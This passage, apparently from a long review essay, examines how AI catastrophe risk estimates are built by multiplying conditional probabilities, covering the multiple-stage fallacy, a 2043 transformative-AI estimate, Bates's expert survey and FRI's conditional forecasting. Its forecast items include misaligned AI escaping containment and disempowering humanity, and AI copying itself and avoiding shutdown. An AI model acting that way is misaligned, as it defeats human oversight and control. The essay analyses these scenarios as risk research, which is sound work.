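Kaufman concedes that imagining a long run of surprising successes is very hard, and says this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He also admits that his first version contained so many categories of "other" failures that they alone gave a 75% chance of failing. His remedy is to check the estimates for consistency. For example, someone who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China has contradicted themselves, unless they think any war would be with both countries at once.

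His argument for listing the steps is that it makes people think about them, and so protects against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long or difficult a project will be. A single overall probability of AI catastrophe still depends on beliefs about whether anyone will build dangerous systems and whether people could stop them. Merging those beliefs into one figure doesn't remove their errors, and makes the errors harder for others to find. Yudkowsky could criticise Silver so precisely only because Silver had published the stages.

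Kaufman's example of the method working is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many visitors will become customers. If 40% of visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket and 50% of those pay, then 2% of visitors buy. Kaufman says that such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a shop can measure the rate at each step. Its 50% is the observed share of people with the product in their basket who pay, so it is already conditional on the earlier steps. Nobody has such data for AI catastrophes, so forecasters have to guess the conditional probabilities. The funnel shows that multiplying is right when an event really does need many steps, as a purchase does, but it doesn't show that people can guess the inputs well.

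Kaufman also complains that Yudkowsky's evidence consists of two examples, one of which, cryonics, has no outcome yet. Psychological experiments support both sides. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants who read about a former student activist called Linda thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, and multiplying guards against it because a product of probabilities can never exceed any of its factors. But people also tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately than when they judge it as a whole, an effect called unpacking. This would have raised Kaufman's total for failure, because he listed the ways cryonics could fail. Neither effect shows how a chain of conditional guesses compares with a direct forecast on a real question.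 A survey covered in the next section comes closer, because it compared direct with multiplied answers about AI.

Yudkowsky's treatment of Silver suggests testing any estimate of this type by multiplying only the last few factors and asking whether the result would be believable if the earlier steps had already happened. Carlsmith's last two premises give a 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% chance of existential catastrophe if power-seeking AI had already done more than $1 trillion of damage. Some people will find that reasonable and others will find it absurdly low, but it is easier to judge than his overall estimate of 5%.

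### Transformative AI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method to AI timelines in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at or below the cost of a human, which they put at $25 an hour. This is a much higher bar than AI that is brilliant but expensive, or cheap but uneven in ability. Each of their ten probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

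| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
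| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Making the 16% for running costs certain raises it only to 2.5%, and no other single change does as much.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They kept the steps general to cover many routes, and they say their 46% for chips and power is far higher than it would be if they did not assume the earlier steps had succeeded. The same method gives 41% by 2100, so ten steps do not always produce a tiny probability.

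In the forum thread *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1 likely*, a commenter addressed as Paul argued that several of the steps trade off against one another. Very good algorithms need fewer chips, and very capable AI can make do with worse robots. He compared treating each step as a separate hurdle to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average and answering 1 in 32, on the assumption that all five would have to be above average. For five independent bell curves the right answer is 50%, because high values can make up for low ones. Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional. Paul answered that conditioning doesn't help if the steps were never necessary. He seems to be right, because even a correct conditional probability that all five are above average leaves out most of the ways for the sum to be high.

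Other critics found steps where the conditioning looked incomplete. The 70% factor for war depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. But that step already assumes the world has massively scaled up chip production, so Taiwan should matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and allowed that the pair might have been too anchored to today's supply chain. Another commenter thought a severe depression was much less likely to stop an AI boom than the pair assumed. Raising that factor, the last in the chain, from 95% to 99% would still leave the total at 0.4%.

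The most damaging objection was that the last five steps count extreme events that could derail progress but not those that could speed it up. These steps multiply to 38%, which implies a 62% chance that a world otherwise on course for transformative AI would be derailed. One commenter proposed three "rerailments": an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AI, and an economic boom that increases investment in the field. If each has a 5% chance, there is about a 14% chance that at least one puts a derailed world back on course, and the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the estimate is still about 3%.

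The commenter admitted that this calculation is generous, since a world that is off course might be decades behind. Still, Sanders replied that they hadn't explicitly given such scenarios any probability and that it was "very reasonable to do so". Including this omitted route changes the answer far more than adjusting any single step.

Sanders also wrote that the small product came from their uncertainty about the future. Yudkowsky's critique targets this kind of reasoning. Someone who is unsure whether AI progress will be fast or slow may reasonably give each of five steps about a 50% chance. But if progress turns out to be fast, most of the steps will probably succeed together, so multiplying the five probabilities counts roughly the same doubt five times.

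By late 2026 about a sixth of the 20-year window has passed, and the software steps look considerably easier. In 2023 Sanders thought it was clear that nobody had the algorithms for general AI. The abilities of current AI agents should raise the 60% estimate, although "nearly all human work" also includes jobs such as teaching children to swim, which Sanders gave as an example of something AI might be slow to learn. Running costs are already far below $25 an hour for a good deal of desk work. Money is also more plentiful, and Sanders argued that AI research is limited more by willingness to spend than by a shortage of clever people. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when the paper appeared. On its first day of trading in November 2026, investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

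Self-driving cars are a more specific test, because Sanders said in advance how they would change his mind. Wide deployment in the US by 2030, with little elsewhere, would be neutral. Trouble with rare situations would lower his forecast, and superhuman driving on many measures, not just crashes, would raise it. So far the evidence is mixed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week and, by the company's own analysis, have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from freeways that month, after several had driven into a construction closure.

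The same cars are relevant to the 16% for running costs, the lowest of the ten figures. That figure depends on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. Paul pointed out that driving uses a substantial part of the brain, while self-driving cars use about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the estimate looks far too high. Sanders called the argument excellent, but replied that the cars of 2023 generalised poorly to new places. He also said that cutting the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That change alone would bring the total to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

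Raising all three software steps to 90% gives 7.6%. Making them certain gives 10.4%, the highest estimate software progress can produce if the other seven figures stay the same. Whether transformative AI by 2043 is improbable now depends mainly on robots, chips and the five derailments, and the critics' points about trade-offs and missing routes apply most directly to these steps.

### The same errors in reverse

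Listing many routes to an outcome can cause the opposite error and make the outcome look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one succeeds. If the ten are really one route described in ten ways, the chance is 10%. It falls in between if the routes all depend on the same unknown fact but are otherwise independent. If that fact gives all ten routes a 19% chance or all ten a 1% chance, with even odds, each route still has a 10% chance on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%.

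When a model combines alternative routes to an outcome, reluctance to give extreme probabilities inflates the total. Ten independent routes with a true probability of 1% each give a total of 9.6%, but an analyst who won't go below 5% for any route gets 40%. A motivated pessimist will also be tempted to list more routes.

Dependence between routes can also raise the total. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that measures against one bad AI scenario can make another worse. Restricting access to powerful models makes misuse harder but concentrates power, and distributing them widely does the reverse. Suppose that misuse has a 10% chance of ending in disaster under tight control and 50% under wide distribution, that these figures are reversed for concentration of power, and that the two policies are equally likely. Each danger then has a 30% chance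 overall. Treating them as independent gives a 51% chance of at least one disaster, but if they are independent only once the policy is fixed, the correct figure is 55%.

Nate Soares (2022), also of MIRI, makes the best-known argument of this type in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He puts the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90%, because so many things have to go right to prevent it and any one failure could be fatal. A leading organisation needs enough time to make its system safe, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers have to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure.

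If any of several failures would cause ruin, survival requires every step to succeed, so Yudkowsky's criticisms apply to Soares's estimate of survival. Soares raises this himself and agrees that the steps are correlated, mainly through humanity's competence. He therefore thinks survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities, and at least as likely as the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. But he considers that chance small, citing the US government's response to COVID-19.

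The floor on survival is slightly less solid than Soares suggests. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and solves each problem with probability 95%, and otherwise it solves each with probability 50%, the chance of survival is 6% with ten problems and 3.6% with 20. The floor stays at 10% only if competence makes success nearly certain on every problem. Soares also accepts that good technical solutions might make up for badly run organisations, so some of his requirements are not strictly necessary, and that some other technology might let humanity avoid the alignment problem altogether. All of these considerations make survival more likely than a simple product would suggest.

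The blogger titotal objected in the comments that the argument also leaves out a step, because it assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped to edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is a low bar, and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go play after about three days of practice against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defends this step with its own disjunctive argument that AI systems could have many separate advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough for AI to outperform humans quickly in science and engineering.

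Every item on that list depends on the same further step, from outperforming people in science to defeating them. If that step has only a 40% chance, Carlsmith's original figure for disempowerment, adding more advantages can't raise the probability of defeat by this path above 40%. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that real disasters usually mix the two structures, with several routes that each need several conditions. An estimate of AI risk therefore has to track which conditions the routes share, since doubt about a shared condition lowers the probability of every route that needs it.

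## Replacing single probabilities with the spread of expert answers

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about his premises, and a model with one number per premise loses that disagreement. Alex Bates, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, tried to preserve it in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) by surveying 42 people about the steps to an AI catastrophe and running simulations on the full spread of their answers. The headline result was a risk of 1.6%, although the same people put it at 23.2% when asked directly. Only some of the causes of this gap are reasons to worry less.

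### The survey and the simulations

Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The Fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its direction. Because the contest question assumed AGI, Bates dropped Carlsmith's timelines premise. Bates also added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, since the Fund was asking about AI that escapes human control.

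The respondents came from three online communities that often discuss AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. They gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and a direct estimate of the overall risk.

| Step | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
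| Nobody orders the AGI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until humanity loses power for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| *Product of the six steps* | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| *Direct estimate* | 23.2% | 39.1% |

On a logarithmic scale, disagreement about the fifth step, whether people could contain a misaligned AI, explains about 62% of the difference between the experts' product and the full group's, though Bates thought it explained almost all of the difference between the groups. Another 22% comes from the experts thinking it less likely that somebody would order a catastrophe on purpose.

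Bates borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people who worry about AI have been systematically overestimating it.

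### Why most runs come out low

High and low answers cancel out in a sum but not in a product. Bates's example starts with four draws of 60% and one of 10%, whose product is about 1.3%. A final draw of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%, because multiplying by 100% changes nothing.

A simplified case shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that for each of six steps, half of the answers are 20% and half are 100%, so the average answer is 60%. Multiplying the six averages gives 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If each run instead draws one answer at random for each step, the typical run contains three of each and gives 0.2³, or 0.8%. About two thirds of all runs fall below 1%, because a draw of 20% cuts the product to a third of what the average would give, while a draw of 100% raises it by only two thirds.

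The average of all the runs is still 4.7%. One run in 64 draws 100% every time and gives a risk of 100%, and that single run supplies a third of the average. The rare high runs make up exactly for the many low ones. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers chosen. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E is the average, as before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If X and Y are independent, the covariance is zero, and the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The same holds for six independent factors. Widening the spread of the answers while keeping their averages fixed therefore lowers the typical result but leaves the expected risk where it was.

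Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the risk in the typical run also depends on how the analyst frames the question. If the same six steps had to go right for humanity to survive, as in Soares's argument, the typical run would give a 0.8% chance of survival and a 99.2% risk, so uncertainty about the steps would seem to make the world more dangerous. The average stays the same in both framings.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had a good reason to look at the spread, because they wanted to know how likely it is that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy. That probability depends on how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, and more spread can increase it a great deal. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilisations or none, for example, the average is five billion, but the chance that there are none is still 50%. The chance of catastrophe, by contrast, is itself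 an average over the possible worlds.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

The average of Bates's 5,000 runs was about 9.65%, roughly half of the 18.7% in the table. If spread alone can't move the average, the runs should average to the product of the six steps. The two figures differ because they use different kinds of average.

The percentages in the table are geometric means of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 99% is odds of 99. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product, which here is about 12.2, or 92% as a probability. The arithmetic mean of 60% and 99% is 79.5%. For 40% and 1%, the geometric mean of odds is 7.6% and the arithmetic mean is 20.5%. When the answers lie on the same side of 50%, the geometric mean of odds is further from 50% than the arithmetic mean.

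All six steps have averages above 50%, so this method raised them. Bates also used it on the 5,000 products, which are mostly far below 50%, and there it lowered the result. Asked about this in the comments, Bates said the change of method in the last line of the table was deliberate, to copy earlier estimates. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives 9.74%, and the small difference from the simulated 9.65% comes from random sampling and some unanswered questions.

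The same 42 sets of answers can therefore produce very different totals:

| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiplied | 9.74% |
| 5,000 mixed runs, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
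| Each person's own six answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| 5,000 mixed runs, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% is nearly twelvefold. Changing which average is used for the steps explains a factor of about two, and changing which average is used for the total explains a factor of six. Neither factor comes from admitting uncertainty about the steps.

The 17.3% and 9.65% figures are both arithmetic means of products, but the first keeps each person's answers together and the second mixes answers from different people. Missing answers may account for some of the gap, but covariance probably explains most of it. People who think one step is likely tend to think other steps are likely too, and mixing their answers removes that correlation.

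Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one probability below 10%. One gave four such answers, two gave three, two gave two and five gave one, for a total of 19 out of at most 252 answers. When the simulation mixes answers from different respondents, at least 37% of the runs contain one of these low answers. Bates found more correlation between answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment step, but judged it too weak to matter much. That may be right for the shape of the distribution, but the correlation changes the average by nearly a factor of two.

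One of the commenters showed how large the effect could get with two imaginary experts. One gives 10% for each of six steps and the other gives 99%, so their products are one in a million and 94%. Averaging the two products gives 47%. Mixing the experts' answers, by drawing each step's answer at random from either expert, gives an average of only 2.6%, because almost every run includes several of the first expert's answers. Mixing makes sense if the experts' judgements on each step are separate and equally likely to be right. If they disagree because they have different views of how AI works, as Carlsmith's reviewers seem to, the analyst should keep each person's answers together.

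### Direct answers against multiplied ones

The survey also bears on the multiple-stage fallacy, because the same people gave both a direct estimate and a probability for each step. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the same kind of average over each person's own product of steps was 2.3%, so multiplying the steps lowered the answer tenfold. Bates instead compared 23.2% with 18.7%, the product of the average answers for each step, and concluded that the respondents were quite consistent. But the product of the averages need not be close to any respondent's own product.

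Part of this gap is an artefact. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% so that the odds could be calculated, which puts a floor under the direct estimates. A product of several small answers can still be one in a million, and a geometric mean is very sensitive to such values. Even so, the result fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that splitting an event into steps makes it look less likely. It doesn't settle his dispute with Kaufman, because nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. Someone who thinks listing the steps corrects an exaggerated first impression can read the same gap as evidence that the correction was needed.

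### Which average to bet on

Bates did not rely only on the 1.6% and wrote that the distribution mattered more than any single summary of it. The contest, however, asked for a single probability at which one would be willing to bet.

A commenter objected with an example in which a fair coin flip determines which of two biased coins is flipped next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the chances of heads and tails don't add up to 100%.

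Bates replied that the essay averaged odds, not probabilities, and the geometric mean of odds does give 50% here. The reply works only because the example is symmetrical. If the two coins land heads 1% and 49% of the time, the true chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A bet that pays $80 for heads and charges $20 for tails would earn the player $5 a round on average. Someone who believed the 9% figure would refuse it, expecting to lose about $11 a round.

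According to the commenters, 7.6% of the simulation's runs had a risk above 35%. If those runs represent worlds we might be in, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when the numbers are forecasts by different people. Supporters point out that it beat the arithmetic mean in two large tests on forecasting records. Also, evidence that doubles each expert's odds doubles the geometric mean of those odds, so the result is the same whether the update comes before or after the forecasts are combined. *Average probabilities, not log odds* instead recommends the arithmetic mean for a reader who doesn't know which of two experts to trust. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and the other 1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

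The choice of average depends on why the experts differ. If each has weighed all the arguments, including the other's, the disagreement is partly noise, and the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default. If each has reasoned from a different assumption, and only one of the assumptions can be true, the reader is in the coin-flipper's position and should use the arithmetic mean. A leading advocate of the geometric mean of odds makes the same exception.

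Bates's 1.6% fits neither case well. If the 5,000 runs are possible worlds, as the essay describes them, the arithmetic mean applies and gives about 9.65%, or 17.3% with each person's answers kept together. If the inputs are forecasts to be pooled, there is no reason to pool the mixed runs, because each one combines answers from up to six people into a set that nobody believes as a whole. Almost every respondent thought the risk was higher than 1.6%.

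The figure also depends heavily on a few people's low answers. When Bates followed a commenter's suggestion and dropped the lowest 10% of answers to each question, about four answers, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### What the spread is good for

Bates's defence of looking at the whole distribution doesn't depend on the averages. In one of the comments, Bates gives the example of someone who buys a house with a 10% chance of an electrical fire each year, then learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. The risk is really 50% a year in those houses and about 1% in the others. The owner of a dangerous house should rewire it or sell, while the owner of a safe one needn't do much. Neither should plan for a 10% risk, and both would benefit greatly from finding out which kind of house they own.

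To find which step would be most useful to investigate, Bates compared the answers drawn in safe runs (risk below 3%) with those drawn in dangerous runs (risk above 35%). Answers about incentives were similar in both. Probabilities below about 20% that alignment is hard appeared often in safe runs but hardly ever in dangerous ones. The answers that best separated the two groups were the probability that nobody orders a catastrophe, with a dividing line at about 60%, and the probability that misaligned AI grows too powerful to contain, with a dividing line at about 50%. Bates set the first aside because an AI that carries out such an order is also a disaster, and concluded that containment was the most valuable question. One version of the essay's summary lists alignment instead, but the analysis supports containment.

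This agrees with the finding that Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most about disempowerment and alignment difficulty, and for the same reason. A step separates safe runs from dangerous ones if people's answers to it vary a lot, especially if some of them are very low. After Bates removed the lowest answers, containment was the only step where the remaining answers still differed by a factor of ten or more. The method identifies what these respondents disagree about, so it would miss a step that they had all misjudged in the same way.

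The comparison to the house has a more basic problem. Somebody can check whether the electrician did the wiring, but a survey answer of 50% doesn't show whether there is anything to check. One respondent may be certain that our survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. Another may think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, with even odds. Both answer 50%, and the simulation treats them identically, although only the second could learn much from research now. The spread between respondents measures their disagreement, and using it as the range of worlds we might be in requires a further assumption.

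Bates also checked that the many low runs weren't peculiar to the survey. Using only the experts' answers, 35% to 40% of the runs fell below 3%, instead of half. The share was about the same when Bates took Carlsmith's and his reviewers' numbers, set the probability of AGI to 100% and multiplied the odds by 1.5 to match the Fund's estimate, a step Bates admits has no methodological justification. When Bates moved Carlsmith's values by no more than 1%, the skew vanished. The checks confirm that disagreement causes the skew, but they are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own 2023 contest, while noting that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

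### Changing the structure

All of these runs keep Carlsmith's chain of steps and vary only the numbers in it. Bates briefly tested the structure by merging steps until four remained. Very low risk estimates became rarer, because fewer steps leave fewer chances to draw a very low answer, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Bates also pointed out a larger structural problem but did not model it. The chain treats AGI as a single system that people either contain or don't. If containing one system does nothing to contain the next, every new system adds to the overall risk.

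Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much a model's structure can affect the risk estimate, even for someone who claims to know nothing. He comments on a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which catastrophe requires four layers of protection to fail: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, the AI turns out to be aligned, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

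Grossi argues that 50% is the wrong figure for the last layer. People will probably oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of all oversight methods depend on aligned AI, then once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of success, and the risk rises to 9.4%. Treating a ban on research as another crude form of oversight, which has also failed by this point, raises the risk to 10.4%. (He calls the first change an increase of roughly a third, but 9.4% is half as much again as 6.25%.)

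The argument about oversight is sound, but the exact figures depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Grossi shows this by considering a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of failure, it halves the original risk to 3.1%. If it later turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failure, the risk drops to 0.39%, although the analyst has learned only how to count the stories. Giving each layer even odds doesn't protect the estimate from the choice of structure, because the structure determines what counts as a layer.

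### Adding time

Bates returned to the structure of the model in a 2023 follow-up essay for Open Philanthropy's contest. Carlsmith's chain gives the probability that AI ever gets through all the steps to catastrophe. Bates thought it was better to ask whether AI gets there before something else happens, and built a model of which of three outcomes happens first.

Bates simulated a race between three outcomes. The first is a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. The second is a catastrophe from another source, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or people using AI as a weapon. The third is that researchers solve alignment so completely that AI can no longer escape control. Bates drew the time each event takes from the survey answers and ran the race thousands of times. This time Bates kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages, so that any change in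 the result would come from the model's structure.

The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. The starting figure is close to the arithmetic means above, not to 1.6%. The risk fell because respondents' dates overlap. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060, so a model that uses only the medians always puts the solution a few years after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution strictly before the catastrophe, and a model that uses a spread of dates can include those cases.

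Some of the 3.1 percentage points went to other catastrophes that happened first, so the total risk to humanity falls by less. In the model, building AGI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to work on alignment. People who expect AGI soon should therefore expect a smaller benefit from adding time.

The model makes two optimistic assumptions. It treats solving alignment as a single event that permanently ends the danger, which Bates considered probably wrong. It may also count the chance of solving alignment in time twice. Respondents who gave a 57% chance that people would permanently lose control had presumably already allowed for that possibility, in which case the race subtracts it again. This would be hard to avoid without a new survey that asked for the risk if alignment remained unsolved.

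### Combining the chain with outside evidence

Another way to handle doubts about the structure is to give Carlsmith's chain of six premises only part of the weight. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project did this in 2023 with an interactive model built in Analytica, a program that draws models as diagrams of linked boxes. Users can set the probability of each premise with a slider, or select the numbers of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, and see the result.

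Users can also replace the single numbers with distributions. For each premise, the program fits a bell curve to the logarithm of the odds that the reviewers gave. The resulting distribution gives a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%, and a 10% chance that an expert would put it above 15%. Starting from Carlsmith's own numbers, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the user widens the spread. The mean stays almost flat, and dips slightly only because the program holds each premise's median fixed, not its mean. The modellers concluded, as the formula above implies, that the falling median doesn't mean a lower probability of catastrophe. Their model draws the premises independently, though they think the real ones are probably correlated, so it can't show how much correlation would raise the mean.

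The outside evidence is a set of broad comparisons that don't depend on any chain of steps. Humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, which suggests that a more intelligent AI might displace humans. But past predictions of doom have mostly failed, predictions about new technology often overstate its effects, and people tend to act on warnings more than forecasters expect. Users rate how strongly this evidence points to catastrophe, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe), and decide how much weight to give it relative to the chain.

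These two choices can matter more than any of the premises. In a simple weighted average that gives Carlsmith's 5% three times the weight of the outside evidence, an outside figure of 1% produces a combined risk of 4%. Setting the alignment-difficulty premise to 100% raises the combined risk to about 10%. Raising the outside figure from 1% to 40% instead, with all six premises unchanged, raises it to 14%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended giving the outside evidence as much weight as the chain of premises. That would make the combined risk even more sensitive to a rating that users have very little basis for choosing.

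Participants at the same workshop found problems with the chain that no weighting can fix. They thought $1 trillion of damage was an odd milestone for an AI that gained power quietly and legally, since it might not cause visible damage until it was too late. They also wanted to split the alignment premise in two, because how hard it is to build an aligned system is a separate question from how likely somebody is to build a misaligned one. If both kinds of system exist at once, the aligned ones might help contain the others, so each of Carlsmith's later premises needs a single probability that covers worlds with and without that help.

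## Asking forecasters which findings would change their estimate

Surveys like Bates's record how likely people think each step is, but not what evidence would change their minds. In conditional forecasting, a forecaster gives the probability of a catastrophe, then gives it again assuming some earlier event has happened, such as a war between major powers. If the two figures are far apart and the event is reasonably likely, the forecaster's estimate depends heavily on whether the event happens. This is a sensitivity analysis of the forecaster's beliefs, and it works even without an explicit model.

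The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has applied this method to AI in two large studies. Both score each possible finding by its value of information.

### Calculating the value of a question

Call the catastrophe U and the earlier event C. The value of learning whether C happens is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

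D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q and is zero if they are equal. The formula weights the size of the shift after each answer by how likely that answer is.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it could. Her two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%, so her estimate if it couldn't is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

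With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 for the rise to 28% and 0.00267 for the fall to 15.7%. The value of the question is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045. The most informative question possible would be whether the catastrophe itself happens, and for someone at 20% its value is 0.217. Alice's question therefore provides about 2.1% of the information she could possibly gain. (Its first-order Sobol index, which uses variances instead of logarithms, is about 2.2%.)

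Dividing by the maximum makes it possible to compare people with very different estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, so even an excellent question has a small absolute value for them. One sceptic in the study noticed a related inconsistency in their own forecast. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it must be too low and should rise tenfold.

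### Twenty-two people who disagree

FRI ran the study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical about AI risk, and nine of these were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The other eleven were worried about AI, and were mostly safety researchers and other specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. Rosenberg's article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

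Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics said.

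The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers might change people's estimates. They forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each and spent about an hour on each of four others, some of which repeated earlier questions. Nearly all concerned events by 2030. The table shows some of the most informative, plus one on mathematics that has since become interesting. Each figure is a separate group median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other.

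| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: share of maximum information | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 2.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2.0% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0% |
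| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1.4% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 0.9% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 0.4% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.5% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 0.3% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 0% |

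For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated this as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared, which seems right. But that makes these questions less useful, because they don't identify the evidence. Several popular topics had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

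### How much of the gap would close

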